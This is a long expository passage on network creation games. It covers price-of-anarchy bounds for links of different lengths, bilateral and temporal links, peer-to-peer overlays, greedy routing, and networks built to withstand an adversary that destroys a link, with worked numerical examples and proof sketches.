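Suppose a direct link between u and v would have length w and cost αw. If the existing route were longer than (α + 1)w, u would gain by buying the link, because the shorter trip to v alone would save u more than αw. In an equilibrium, a route is therefore at most α + 1 times as long as the direct link. At α = 10, two players 100 km apart may have to use a route of up to 1,100 km. In the optimum, the route is at most α/2 + 1 times as long as the direct link, or 600 km in this example, because a planner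 counts the saving to both players.

The proof of the √α limit on the diameter relied on long routes passing through many players. When links differ in length, a long route may pass through only one, so the proof no longer applies.

For example, take 99 towns that are each 20 km from an exchange, and a hub 100 km from the exchange. Every direct link is as long as the trip via the exchange, so two towns are 40 km apart and each town is 120 km from the hub. The cheapest network is a star around the exchange, with 2,080 km of links. At α = 10, a star around the hub, with 11,980 km of links, is an equilibrium if the hub owns them all. A town that linked to the exchange would pay 200 and shorten its route there by 200 km, from 220 km to 20 km. Its other routes would not get shorter, because the exchange's only other link leads to the hub, so the town would gain nothing overall.

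In a star, both the creation cost and the usage cost are proportional to the total length of the links, so the equilibrium costs 11,980/2,080, or about 5.8, times the optimum. With more towns the ratio approaches 6, which is (α + 2)/2. Unlike in the original game, where all stars cost the same, the cost here depends on who is at the centre, and no single player gains by correcting a bad choice of centre.

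Bilò and colleagues proved that an equilibrium never costs more than (α + 2)/2 times the optimum if the lengths obey the triangle inequality, meaning that no direct link is longer than a detour. Their proof compares the equilibrium with the optimum one pair of players at a time, adding the price of any link between the two players to twice the distance between them.

- If the equilibrium links the pair, they cost α + 2 times the direct length. They cost at least twice the direct length in any network.
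- If only the optimum links them, they cost at most 2(α + 1) times the direct length in the equilibrium, by the limit on routes, and α + 2 times in the optimum. This ratio is also at most (α + 2)/2.
- If neither links them, the optimum's route from u to v passes some player z. Since u has not bought a link to z, d(u, z) + d(u, v) ≤ (α + 2) · w(u, z) + d(z, v). The same holds with u and v exchanged. Adding the two inequalities cancels the distances to z and leaves 2d(u, v) ≤ (α + 2)(w(u, z) + w(z, v)). The last bracket is at most the distance between u and v in the optimum.

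For arbitrary lengths, the limit on routes still holds if we apply it to each leg of the shortest possible route. Friedemann, Lenzner and colleagues (2021) used it in *Efficiency and Stability in Euclidean Network Design* to prove an upper bound of 2(α + 1). At α = 100 this is 202, compared with 2,601 from the earlier bound of ((α + 2)/2)². The lower bound is still (α + 2)/2, which is 51 at α = 100.

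The proof of the upper bound starts by marking, for each link in the optimum, a shortest route in the equilibrium between that link's two ends. The marked links cost at most α + 1 times as much as the optimum's links. A player who dropped all its unmarked links could still follow the optimum's routes by replacing each link with its marked route, which is at most α + 1 times as long. The player's unmarked links therefore cost at most α + 1 times its total distance in the optimum. The same bound holds for its total distance in the equilibrium.

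For straight-line distances, Friedemann and colleagues showed that the ratio also grows in proportion to α as the number of dimensions increases. It is not known whether such a game always has an equilibrium, so they also looked for networks that are nearly stable. When α is at most the cube root of n, their algorithm builds a network whose total cost is within a constant factor of the optimum and in which no player could reduce its cost by more than a constant factor.

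Players may also be able to pay for a faster link. In *Quality of Service in Network Creation Games*, Cord-Landwehr, Mäcker and Meyer auf der Heide (2014) let the buyer choose a link's length x, which represents its delay. The price p(x) falls as x grows. If p(x) = 100/x, a link of length 10 costs 10, so any player can reach any other for a total of 20 in price and distance, and no two players in an equilibrium are more than 20 apart. For p(x) = α/x, the price of anarchy is at most of order (√α)/m, where m is the shortest length available.

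### Long links that both ends must pay for

Gawendowicz and colleagues study the bilateral version, in which the players at both ends of a link each pay α times its length. With arbitrary lengths, the ratio can still be α + 1 even when coalitions of any size can change their links together.

In their example, all players except v are at distance 0 from one another. The only connection to v is a link of length α + 1 from one of them, u. Any other player in the group could have a link of length 1 to v, but would pay α for it and save exactly α in distance. Player v would save α on its distance to every other player, but the player at the other end of the new link gains nothing and refuses. Every coalition that could improve the network needs such a player, so the network is stable. It costs α + 1 times as much as one with a short link. The upper bound is again 2(α + 1), even if two players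 can cooperate only to add a link.

This example violates the triangle inequality, because u's link to v is much longer than the detour through a neighbour. When lengths obey the inequality, cooperation helps. The star around the distant hub is still pairwise stable, because a town would pay 200 for its half of a link to the exchange and save only 200. But the 99 towns could jointly build a tree in which each has at most ten links to other towns and no two are more than four links apart. Each town would pay at most 4,000. Its distance to each of the other 98 would fall from 240 km to at most 160 km, saving at least 7,840, so every town would gain.

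The proof that full cooperation limits the ratio uses the same idea. Let D be the total distance from the optimum's most central player to everyone else. At least half of the players are within 2D/n of that player, and therefore within 4D/n of one another. If their distances were too long, they could build a tree with about 3n/√α links each, costing each player at most 12√α · D. Players somewhat farther out could then each link to one of them. Fewer than √α players remain, too few to add much to the total. Total distances are therefore at most of order √α times the optimum's. When α is at most n, the same bound applies to the total cost, and examples show that its order of growth is right.

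The table compares the cases at α = n = 10,000.

| Lengths | Who can change links together | Worst known ratio | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Any coalition | 10,001 | 20,002 |
| Triangle inequality | Two players, to add one link | About 3,334 | 10,001 |
| Triangle inequality | Any coalition | About 6.5 | 10,001 |

The 6.5 comes from a network with 9,951 players at one site and 49 in a line extending from it. Neighbours in the line are 1 apart, and all other direct links between different places have length 2. Skipping the next player in line would add 10,000 to the cost of a link, while the distances to everyone farther out add up to at most 1,225. The line is therefore stable, although a star around the site would have a much lower total cost.

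If α and n both grow a hundredfold, the first two ratios grow about a hundredfold and the third about tenfold. But the √α bound has large constants, so with α = n it falls below α + 1 only for more than about 2.3 million players.

Even if one player can propose several links at once, with each new neighbour's consent, the best upper bound is still α + 1 for α up to n. When α is above n², the ratio is of order n however much the players cooperate.

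### Peers that care about detours

A peer-to-peer overlay is a network of computers that exchange data directly over the Internet. Its links are stored addresses, so a long one costs no more to keep than a short one. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, in *On the Topologies Formed by Selfish Peers*, presented in 2006, model peers who want quick lookups without maintaining too many links. A peer pays

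cost(v) = α · (number of links v keeps) + Σ stretch(v, w),

where the stretch is the delay along the overlay's best route divided by the direct delay. Links work in one direction only. A detour to a nearby peer now matters as much as a proportionally equal detour to a distant one, whereas the original game counts only absolute distance.

If the stretch to some peer exceeded α + 1, a direct link would pay. All stretches together therefore cost at most (α + 1) · n(n − 1), and the links cost at most α · n(n − 1). In any connected overlay, each peer needs at least one link and every stretch is at least 1, so the optimum costs at least αn + n(n − 1). The price of anarchy is thus at most

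(2α + 1)(n − 1) / (α + n − 1),

which is of the order of α or n, whichever is smaller. Moscibroda and colleagues proved that this order is tight.

A natural-looking overlay can be a bad equilibrium. Suppose that 1,000 peers in a city are 2 milliseconds from one another and 51 milliseconds from a distant server, and α = 100. Every peer links only to the server, which links to every peer. The delay between two peers is then 102 milliseconds, a stretch of 51. Another link would cost a peer 100 and save it only 50, so no peer adds one. This overlay costs about 23 times as much as a star around one of the peers.

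An overlay may also have no equilibrium, in which case the price of anarchy is undefined. Moscibroda and colleagues showed that peers may keep changing their links forever even if nobody joins or leaves, and that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

### Routing without a map of the network

Shortest routes are useful only if players can find them, which usually requires tables describing the whole network. In greedy routing, each node uses only positions to pass a message to a neighbour closer to the destination. *Strategic Network Creation for Enabling Greedy Routing* (Berger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) uses the overlay cost above but counts only routes on which every step brings the message closer to its destination. A player with no such route to some other player incurs a very large penalty.

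They adapted the earlier peer-to-peer example to show that five points in the plane can have no equilibrium. At α = 0.6, three of the players, a, b and c, have settled choices, and the other two, y and z, go round in a circle:

1. Player z has a link to b, while y reaches b by a detour through a with a stretch of about 1.55. A link to b would also shorten y's route to c, so y buys it.
2. Player z can now reach b through y, so it moves its own link from b to c.
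3. Player y can now reach c through z as quickly as through b. Its link to b saves only 0.55 and costs 0.6, so y drops it.
4. Player z has lost its route to b through y. The detour to b through c is slightly worse than the one to c through b, so z moves its link back to b.

The best general guarantee is therefore approximate stability. Each player can divide the plane around it into eight equal cones and link to roughly the nearest player in each. The resulting network has a stretch of at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. A player with others on all sides owns at most eight links and needs at least two. If all the others are on one side, it owns at most five and needs at least one. Berger and colleagues conclude that no player could reduce its cost to less than a fifth of its current level. The network's total cost is at most eight times the optimum, since every player needs at least one link and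 has a stretch of at least 1 to every other player.

The guarantee improves with more cones and many players. For example, at α = 10, with 10,001 players and 30 cones, no player could save more than about 23 percent. These results also hold in the peer-to-peer game, where the best routes are at least as short. For distances that do not come from points in the plane, the general guarantee is a weaker factor of α + 1.

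### Links that keep a timetable

In the original game, n − 1 links are enough to connect everyone. That may not be true if links are open only at certain times, because a route must then use them in the right order.

In *Temporal Network Creation Games*, Bilò, Gawendowicz and colleagues (2024) consider links that are open only at preset times, such as scheduled flights. Each link costs 1, and players want only to reach everyone, whatever the distance. Bilò and colleagues report that the price of anarchy is between order log n and order √n.

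*The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* explains that the lower bound comes from a hypercube. Each of 1,024 players has a different string of ten bits. The link between two players who differ only in bit i is open at time i, and every other possible link is open at time 11. The 5,120 links open at times 1 to 10 form an equilibrium. They provide exactly one route from each player to any other, which changes the differing bits in order. A player who dropped a link would lose contact with at least one other player, and a link at time 11 could restore contact with only one. The equilibrium costs about five times as much as a planner's solution, which is a tree of 1,023 links open at time 11. The tree connects everyone because this model allows a route to use several links at the same moment.

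If players need to reach only k particular destinations, k replaces n in both bounds. Bilò and colleagues proved that if players can buy links anywhere in the network, the price of anarchy is at least of order √k, although this freedom might be expected to help them.

*The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (2026) studies a game in which the players themselves choose when links are open. A player's cost is α for each time at which it keeps a link open, plus the total number of links on its shortest routes to the other players. The times along a route must strictly increase. A star with one time per link therefore no longer connects everyone, since an outer player can reach only the outer players whose links open later than its own.

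For α ≥ 2, the optimum has two hubs and 2n − 4 links. Each of the other n − 2 players has a link to both hubs. The first hub's links open one after another, and the second hub's links open in the reverse order, so any two of these players can reach each other through one hub in one direction and the other hub on the way back.

The clique in which every link is open only at time 1 is an equilibrium at every link price α. No route can use two of the clique's links, so a player who dropped one would be cut off from the player at the other end. Changing the time of another link would not reconnect them, because no link can open before time 1. With 100 players, the clique has 4,950 links and the optimum has 196. The clique costs 2.8 times as much as the optimum at α = 10 and 25 times as much at α = 10,000.

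For a fixed α, this ratio approaches α/4 + 1/2 as n grows. When α is much larger than n, the ratio is about n/4, so it grows linearly in n if α rises fast enough. *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* only conjectures that the price of anarchy grows without limit in n, but its formula for the clique implies this if α can grow with n.

Much of the loss comes from a bad choice of times. For α ≥ n²/8, the game also has an equilibrium with only 2n − 3 links. With 100 players and α = 10,000, this equilibrium costs at most 1.5 times the optimum, so an operator who proposed a timetable could avoid most of the clique's cost. Without a timetable, the players may never reach an equilibrium. In an example with nine players and α ≥ 3, three of them add and drop links to the same neighbour in turn, each making its best available choice, and after six moves the network returns to its initial state.

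## Staying connected when one link fails

In every game so far, links never fail. Real cables get cut, though, and many of the low-cost networks above are trees, which split in two when any one link is lost. To isolate this risk, we can ignore distances and consider only which players can still reach each other.

### When only reachability counts

In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, Bala and Goyal (2000) study players who form links to gain access to others. The player who starts a link pays for it. In one version, links work in both directions and the length of a route doesn't matter. If reaching another player is worth 1, a player's payoff is the number of players it can reach minus α for each link it buys.

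An equilibrium of this game is either a tree or the empty network. A link on a cycle gives its owner no benefit, so no player keeps one. Suppose a player keeps a link that connects them to k others, so α is at most k. Anyone outside that group could add one link to it and reach at least k + 1 players, a benefit greater than α. So if anyone owns a link, everyone is connected.

With ten players and α = 5, a star in which the outer players own the links is an equilibrium, because each of them pays 5 to reach 9 others. Its social welfare is 90 − 45 = 45, the same as for any other tree. The empty network, with welfare 0, is also an equilibrium, because a player who added the first link would pay 5 to reach only one other player.

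The damage from a failed link depends on the shape of the tree. If the failure leaves k of the n players on one side, it separates 2k(n − k) ordered pairs. With ten players, a failed link separates 18 of the 90 pairs in a star and as many as 50 in a path.

### Links that fail independently

Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model already allows for failures in a limited way. As Kliemann points out, if each link works with probability δ, then δ^d is the chance that a given route of d links works. But the model counts only one route, so a spare route has no value in it.

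*A strategic analysis of network reliability* (Bala and Goyal, 2000) studies players who want to reach as many others as they can, by any route, when links fail independently with the same probability. In a large society with moderate link prices, both the equilibrium networks and the efficient ones stay connected after the loss of any one link. At intermediate prices and reliabilities, however, equilibrium networks may have too few links to be efficient.

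Players may not buy a link even when it would benefit the group more than it costs. Suppose there are three players, each link costs 0.5 and works with probability 0.9, and A and C each own a link to B. A link between A and C would provide a second route between every two players. It would raise the expected number of players A can reach from 1.71 to 1.96. This gain of 0.25 is less than the link costs, so A doesn't buy it. The three players together would gain 0.67, which is more than the link costs.

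Haller and Sarangi (2003), in *Nash Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, let each link have its own probability of failure. This makes the model more realistic but much less informative. Billand, Bravard and Sarangi (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Link Imperfections in Nash Networks*, report that any network is then an equilibrium for some choice of the parameters. They also find that there may be no equilibrium if link prices differ, because players keep exchanging one link for another.

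### One link destroyed after the network is built

Independent failures are a reasonable model of wear, maintenance or natural disasters. Kliemann models an attacker with limited means, who destroys exactly one link. The probability that a given link is the one destroyed can depend on the whole network, and the players know the rule when they build. Player v pays

cost(v) = α · |S(v)| + Σ Pr(e) · loss(e, v),

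where Pr(e) is the probability that the adversary destroys link e, and loss(e, v) is the number of players whom v can't reach without e. The sum, which runs over all links, is the expected number of players that v loses. If the network is disconnected from the start, the cost is infinite.

Only bridges matter for the loss, because any other link has a way round it. If k(e) is the number of players on the smaller side of bridge e, then

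social cost = α · m + Σ Pr(e) · 2k(e)(n − k(e)),

with m links in total and the sum over the bridges.

Kliemann analyses two adversaries in detail. The random adversary picks every link with the same probability, 1/m. The targeted adversary picks a link whose loss separates the most pairs of players, and chooses at random if several tie. For n = 10 and α = 5, three simple networks compare as follows:

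| Network | Creation cost | Expected loss, random | Expected loss, targeted | Social cost, random | Social cost, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Star | 45 | 18 | 18 | 63 | 63 |
| Path | 45 | 36.7 | 50 | 81.7 | 95 |

The cycle through all players is the optimum when α is below 2(n − 1), or 18 for ten players. Any connected network that contains a cycle has at least n links, so it costs at least nα. The cycle through all players has exactly n links, one more than a star, and stays connected when any one of them fails, so it costs exactly nα. In a tree, losing any link separates at least 2(n − 1) ordered pairs of players, so a tree costs at least (n − 1)(α + 2), which is the cost of the star.

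All three networks can be equilibria at these values. In a cycle where each player owns one link, a player who drops it ends up at the end of a path and expects to be cut off from 5 others, which cancels the 5 saved by dropping the link. In a star whose centre owns the links, an outer player expects to be cut off from about 1.9 others, too few to justify a new link.

The path can be an equilibrium only with the targeted adversary, and it is one if, for example, each link belongs to the player nearer the middle. Each player then expects to be cut off from 5 others, so an extra link can't save more than it costs. Moving a link doesn't help either, because the adversary will still separate the path's two halves. With the random adversary, every link is at risk, and the player who owns the middle link would gain by attaching it deeper inside the other half.

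The price of anarchy with the targeted adversary is therefore at least 95/50 = 1.9 for ten players at α = 5. For any even n at α = n/2, the same comparison gives a lower bound of 2 − 1/n.

Kliemann proved that the price of stability is at most 1 + 8/(n − 2) with nine or more players, so large networks always have a nearly optimal equilibrium. For a hundred players, the bound is about 1.08. It holds for both adversaries and for any other adversary that treats players in equivalent positions alike. The cycle is optimal and an equilibrium at low link prices, and the star is optimal and an equilibrium when α is at least 2(n − 1). In between, the star is an equilibrium and costs at most 1 + 2/α times as much as the cycle.

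### The tree of bridges

To bound the worst equilibrium, Kliemann shrinks each part of the network that has no bridges to a single node. The remaining links are the bridges, which form a tree called the bridge tree. For example, a cycle shrinks to one node, and a network that is already a tree stays unchanged.

In the sum of loss(e, v) over all bridges e, each other player w counts once for every bridge on the way from v to w. The sum therefore equals the total distance in the bridge tree from v to the other players. If no route in the bridge tree has more than D links, the sum is at most (n − 1) · D.

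A limit on the number of links is enough to give a rough bound on the price of anarchy. One failure separates at most n²/2 ordered pairs, so an equilibrium with fewer than 2n links costs at most 2nα + n²/2. The optimum costs at least (n − 1)α, so the ratio is O(1 + n/α). This bound is constant when α is at least proportional to n, but with 1,000 players and α = 5, the bound on the ratio is about 102.

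Equilibria have fewer than 2n links because they contain no chords. A chord is a link that joins two players on a cycle without being part of that cycle. Dropping it creates no new bridge, so with the targeted adversary its owner saves α. With the random adversary, a chord has some use because the adversary may destroy it instead of a bridge. Kliemann shows that in that case some player could always do better by buying or moving a link to put a bridge on a cycle. Without chords, each bridgeless part can be built from a cycle by adding paths, each of which brings at least one new player. A path with j new players adds j + 1 links, which is at most two per new player.

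### A constant for each adversary

For the random adversary, Kliemann bounds the length of the bridge tree. Let D be the number of bridges on its longest route, and let v and w be players at the two ends. At least one of them, say v, has at least half of all players beyond the midpoint, so destroying any of the first D/2 bridges would cut v off from at least n/2 players. A link from v to w would put the whole route on a cycle and lower the sum of v's losses over all links by at least Dn/4. The network would have at most 2n links, so each would be destroyed with probability at least 1/(2n), and v's expected loss would fall by at least D/8. In an equilibrium this reduction is at most α, so D ≤ 8α, and there are no bridges when α < 1/8.

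The expected losses of all players then add up to at most 8nα, and the links cost at most 2nα. Since the optimum costs about nα, the price of anarchy is at most 10 + o(1). (The proof assumes the highest possible number of links when it limits D and the lowest when it adds up the losses. With the same number in both places, the constant falls to about 6.)

This argument fails for the targeted adversary, because nobody has a reason to shorten a long branch whose links are never at risk. Kliemann instead considers the critical bridges, those whose loss separates the most pairs of players. Suppose there are q ≥ 3 of them, each with k players on its smaller side. Then they all meet at one node of the bridge tree.

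1. A player v behind one critical bridge loses n − k players if that bridge goes and k if another one does. If v links to a player behind a second critical bridge, both bridges become safe, and v will lose exactly k. The link saves (n − 2k)/q, so in an equilibrium (n − 2k)/q ≤ α.
2. The q groups do not overlap, so n ≥ qk. Together with the first inequality this gives k ≤ 3α.
3. The total loss, 2k(n − k), is then at most 2nα + 18α². When α is below n/6, this is less than 5nα.

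With only one or two critical bridges, protecting them may expose a new critical bridge elsewhere. Kliemann picks the ends of the new link so that the bridges that remain do much less damage. Either the total loss was at most 4nα to begin with, or the link would have saved its buyer at least n/6, in which case α is at least n/6. For such high link prices Kliemann uses the crude limit n² for the total loss, which is at most 6nα. Adding 2nα for the links gives a price of anarchy of at most 8 + o(1). (One failure separates at most n²/2 pairs, and with that limit the same proof gives 7.)

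If players can build links alone, the price of anarchy is bounded by a constant even against the targeted adversary, which always does the most damage it can.

### The link that nobody outside will accept

With bilateral links, the cycle is optimal up to α = n − 1, and the star is optimal above that. The price of stability still tends to 1, but the price of anarchy, measured over pairwise stable networks, changes greatly for the targeted adversary.

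Consider 298 players at α = 5. A hub is linked to the centres of three stars, which have 100, 99 and 98 players. The targeted adversary cuts off the largest star, so each of its players loses 198 others. If one of them had a link to the second star, the adversary would cut off the third star instead, and each player in the largest star would lose only 98 others. The link would cost its endpoint in the largest star 5 and reduce that player's losses by 100.

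A player in the second star would refuse the new link, because it would cost 5 and reduce the number of others that player loses only from 100 to 98. The hub and the players in the third star would save only 1, because the adversary would target the second star instead. So nobody outside the largest star will accept a link from it, and no other new link would make a difference. Since the network is a tree, nobody can drop a link without disconnecting the network.

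This network costs 2,970 for links and 39,600 in expected losses, a total of 42,570. A cycle would cost 2,980, so the ratio is about 14, and with ten times as many players it is about 134. In general, the example costs about 1 + 2n/(9α) times the optimum, and when α is below n − 1, no stable network can cost more than 2 + n/(4α) times the optimum. The price of anarchy is therefore Θ(1 + n/α) for α above 2 and at least nine players, or Θ(n) if α is fixed. No adversary in this model can make it larger by more than a constant factor. If players could form links without the other player's consent, a player in the largest star would buy the link.

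For the random adversary, Kliemann first proved a bound of O(1 + √(n/α)) on the price of anarchy for α above 1/2. *The Price of Anarchy in Bilateral Network Formation in an Adversary Model* (Kliemann, 2013) improved this to a constant, 7 + o(1). A constant bound is hard to prove because the bridge tree of a stable network can be long. At α = 1, for example, a path of about √n players can hang from a large cycle. The player at the end of the path would like a link back to the cycle, but a player on the cycle would gain too little from protecting a few remote players to agree to it.

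The new proof shows that there is essentially only one such path. If two long paths led in different directions, the players at their far ends would both gain enough from a link between them to pay for it. A single long path adds only a limited amount to the total cost, because it can exist in equilibrium only if few players are beyond most of its links.

The random adversary could destroy any bridge, so players at opposite ends of the network often share an interest in a new link. The targeted adversary threatens only one place at a time, and players elsewhere gain almost nothing from moving that threat.

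### More than one failure

All of these proofs assume that only one link fails. A second failure can reverse the ranking of the networks. A cycle that has lost a link is a path, so a second random failure does as much damage as a first one does to a path. With ten players and α = 5, two failures raise the cycle's social cost to 50 + 36.7 = 86.7, while the star's is 45 + 34 = 79. A network of 15 links, in which each player has three links and any two can fail without disconnecting it, has a social cost of 75. The bridge tree doesn't distinguish this network from the cycle, because it is a single node for both. Kliemann gives this as the reason the method seems unsuited to several failures, and leaves that case open.

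*Swap Equilibria under Link and Vertex Destruction* (Kliemann, Shirazi Sheykhdarabadi and Srivastav, 2016) extends the model so that the single failure can destroy either a link or a node. It uses the rules of Alon and colleagues' swap game, in which players exchange links and links have no price. When the failure destroys a random link, every equilibrium is either bridgeless or a star, so the failure separates at most 2(n − 1) ordered pairs of nodes.

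The main step is to show that no route in the bridge tree has more than two links. A longer route would contain four consecutive nodes a–b–c–d, and each node's players here include those behind it. If a swapped its link to b for one to c, a failure of the bridge between b and c would cut it off from b's players instead of those of c and d. Since a has not made this swap, b has at least as many players as c and d together. By the same argument from the other end, c has at least as many as a and b together. Both can't be true, so no such route exists.

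As of 2026, there appears to be no bound on the price of anarchy in Kliemann's game when the adversary destroys two or more links. Research on multiple failures has addressed other questions. *Network connectivity under node failure* (Billand, Bravard and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which equilibria and efficient networks stay connected after losing k nodes. In *Optimal design and defense of networks under link attacks* (Bravard, Charroin and Touati, 2015), an adversary attacks up to k links, but a single designer builds the network and decides which links to protect, so there are no selfish players whose losses could be compared with the optimum.

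## Keeping routes short and backed up when links fail

A ring of 100 players stays connected when it loses a link, so a single failure carries no penalty in Kliemann's game. But the ring becomes a path, and the two players at its ends, who were neighbours, are now 99 steps apart. In three other games, players have a reason to want more than connection. In the first, they are penalized for the distances they expect after a failure. In the second, they insist on a separate backup route to every other player. In the third, they spend a fixed budget to get as many separate routes as possible.

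### Paying for the distances after a failure

Chauhan, Lenzner and colleagues (2016), in *On Selfish Creation of Robust Networks*, combine the basic game with Kliemann's random adversary, which destroys one link. Player v pays

cost(v) = α · |S(v)| + (1/m) · Σ D(v, e),

where m is the number of links, the sum runs over all links e, and D(v, e) is the sum of v's distances to all other players once e is gone. The second part is therefore v's expected total distance. Players may buy two links to the same neighbour, which makes a doubled link.

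If the network has a bridge, every player's expected distance is infinite. Any player could avoid this by buying two links to every other player, so neither an equilibrium nor the optimum has a bridge. This rules out the ordinary star, which is optimal in the basic game when α ≥ 2.

The optimum now takes many more shapes. The table gives the social cost of seven networks with 11 players.

| Network | Links | Expected total distance | Cost at α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
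|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique with every link doubled | 110 | 110 | 220 | 440 | 1,210 | 11,110 |
| Clique | 55 | 112 | 167 | 277 | 662 | 5,612 |
| Two linked hubs, both linked to everyone else | 19 | 184 | 203 | 241 | 374 | 2,084 |
| Star with every link doubled | 20 | 200 | 220 | 260 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Five triangles sharing one node | 15 | 203 | 218 | 248 | 353 | 1,703 |
| Two rings of six sharing one node | 12 | 331 | 343 | 367 | 451 | 1,531 |
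| Ring | 11 | 440 | 451 | 473 | 550 | 1,540 |

When links cost almost nothing, the doubled clique is best, because no failure can lengthen any route in it. Removing one duplicate link saves α but leaves two players with a single link between them. That link fails with probability 1/(n(n − 1) − 1), and its failure would put each of them one step farther from the other. The doubled clique is therefore optimal up to α = 2/(n(n − 1) − 1), or 0.018 for 11 players. As α rises further, the optimum loses its duplicates one at a time. With 11 players, the last is removed at about α = 0.071, and the plain clique is then optimal until α is just below 2.

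Chauhan and colleagues proved these results. For higher link prices, simulations led them to conjecture that the optimum changes from the clique to the doubled star, and then to triangles sharing a node. They also expect the cycles sharing that node to become longer and fewer as the price rises further, until a single ring is left when α is of order n³.

With four or more players, the doubled star can't belong in this sequence, because the network with two hubs has one link fewer and shorter distances, which makes it cheaper at every link price. Each outer player can reach the others through either hub, and if a link fails, only the route between its two ends gets longer, from one step to two. The rest of the sequence fits the table, where the triangles are cheapest at α = 10, the two rings at α = 100, and the single ring above about 109.

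### Two lemmas that carry over the diameter method

In the basic game, a limit on an equilibrium's diameter also limits its cost. Chauhan and colleagues needed two new facts to prove the same for the game where links can fail, because players there care about the network that remains after a failure.

The first is that deleting a link from a bridgeless network of diameter D leaves a network of diameter at most 2D. Suppose the route from x to y used the deleted link. Take the shortest cycle through that link, and let z be a player on the cycle as far from the link as possible. Before the deletion, x and y were each at most D steps from z. At most one of those two routes uses the deleted link, and that route can go round the cycle the other way without getting longer. So x can still reach y through z in at most 2D steps. A ring of 11 players reaches this limit, since its diameter goes from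 5 to 10.

The other fact limits how many links there can be that no owner would ever drop. In the basic game these are the bridges, of which a network has at most n − 1. Here they are the links that belong to a two-link cut, a pair of links whose joint loss would disconnect the network. If a player dropped one of the pair, the other would become a bridge and the player's expected distance would be infinite. Chauhan and colleagues proved that at most 2(n − 1) links belong to such cuts. They first showed that the number is largest when these links come in separate pairs. Deleting both links of a pair splits the network into one more piece, and n players can't form more than n pieces, so there are at most n − 1 pairs. A path with every link doubled reaches this bound.

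The owner of any other link could drop it without creating a bridge. Chauhan and colleagues apply the first lemma twice, once for the dropped link and once for the link the adversary destroys, to show that the owner would then be at most 4D steps from the players behind the dropped link. The owner therefore keeps a link only if enough players are behind it to justify its price, which limits each player's spending on such links to the order of nD. Since the optimum has at least n links and all its distances are at least 1, the price of anarchy is O(D).

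The shortcut argument from the basic game then gives a diameter of at most about 4√α. The new link might itself be the one that fails, but this barely reduces its expected value. A second bound comes from counting the players near a given player u. If the largest expected distance is d, then u has at least on the order of dn/α players nearby. The player farthest from u could link to u and come about d/4 steps closer to each of them. Since that player has not bought the link, the total saving, which is of order d²n/α, is at most of order α, so d is at most of order α/√n.

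The price of anarchy is therefore O(1 + α/√n), which is constant for α up to √n. With a million players and α = 1,000, the proof limits the largest expected distance to 48 steps, while the shortcut argument gives a diameter of about 126. The counting argument gives the lower growth rate when α is below n. When α equals n, both bounds are of order √n, far above the 2^O(√log n) bound known for the basic game. Chauhan and colleagues expect the proof of that bound to be hard to transfer, because its repeated counting would have to work with expected distances.

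### A wide gap and a narrow one

The worst equilibrium they found is the doubled star, which is stable for α ≥ 1 − 1/(2n − 1), regardless of who owns the links. When α is extremely high, only the number of links matters. The doubled star has 2(n − 1) links and the optimal ring has n, so the ratio approaches 2 in large networks. No equilibrium is worse when α is this high, because every link that remains belongs to a two-link cut.

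When α is between √n and these extreme prices, the price of anarchy could be anywhere from a small constant to the upper bound. Chauhan and colleagues were surprised that bad equilibria were hard to construct, since it is easy to add structures that keep players from dropping or moving links. They think the price of anarchy could grow without limit when α is proportional to n.

Their results on the price of stability also leave a gap, most of which can be closed. The price of stability is 1 up to α = 1/(n(n − 1) − 1), where the doubled clique is both optimal and an equilibrium. Between that value of α and twice that value, the price of stability is above 1, because a duplicate link protects the players at both ends but only one of them pays for it. Once the doubled star is stable, the price of stability is at most 2. For 11 players, this leaves the range of α from 0.018 to 0.95 open.

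With 11 players who share the ownership of the links evenly, the plain clique is an equilibrium at link prices between roughly 0.021 and 0.98, because doubling a link would save a player 0.021 in expected distance and dropping one would add about 0.98. The clique becomes optimal at a link price of 0.071, so the price of stability is 1 from there to about 0.98. Below 0.071, the clique and the doubled clique differ in cost by less than 2 percent.

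### Operators that insist on a backup route

A player in that game accepts a long detour if it is unlikely or if avoiding it costs too much. Meirom, Mannor and Orda (2014), in *Formation Games of Reliable Networks*, instead make a second route compulsory. Their players are the Internet's autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the Internet. Some are major operators, such as large Internet providers and search engines, and the rest are minor ones, such as local providers. Links are bilateral, and operator i's cost is

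cost(i) = c · (number of i's links) + Σ w(j) · (d(i, j) + δ · d′(i, j)) / (1 + δ).

The link price c is c_A for a major operator and c_B for a minor one. The weight w(j) is A > 1 if operator j is major and 1 if it is minor. The lengths of the main and backup routes to j are d and d′, and the two routes may not share any operators except their endpoints. If no such pair of routes exists, the cost is infinite.

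The number δ is the weight of the backup route. If failures are rare, traffic nearly always takes the main route and δ is close to 0. If they are so frequent that traffic uses both routes equally, δ is 1.

Meirom and colleagues define the price of reliability as the social cost of the best stable network with the requirement, divided by that of the best stable network without it.

This ratio can be below 1, even though a requirement only removes options, because selfish operators build too few links. One example has five major and 20 minor operators, with A = 10, a link price of 2 for each end, and rare failures.

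- Without the requirement, the major operators form a clique and all minor operators link to the same major one. The social cost is 3,060.
- A planner would link every minor operator to every major one, for a cost of 2,500. Each additional link costs 4 in total and saves 11, of which 10 goes to the minor operator and 1 to the major one. The major operator would have to pay 2 to save 1, so it refuses.
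- With the requirement, a major operator that refused would have no backup route to the minor one. Each minor operator therefore gets a second link, to another major operator. It gets no third, because the requirement is already met. The social cost is 2,920.

The price of reliability is 2,920/3,060, or about 0.95. The requirement moves the network part of the way towards the optimum by making major operators accept links that mostly benefit others.

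Failures must be rare enough for the price of reliability to be below 1 whenever c_A is between 1 and A/2. Meirom and colleagues claim this result without restricting δ, but if δ is 1 in the example, even the cheapest network that satisfies the requirement costs 3,150, more than 3,060, because the longer backup routes count as much as the main ones.

### Where more failures mean fewer links

Frequent failures can also make operators drop links. A link between two major operators in the clique shortens the main route between them from two steps to one, but the backup route still takes two steps through another operator. The link is thus worth A/(1 + δ) to each of them. With A = 10, this is nearly 10 if failures are rare but only 5 if δ is 1. At a link price of 7, the major operators would keep the clique if failures are rare but start dropping links if δ is 1.

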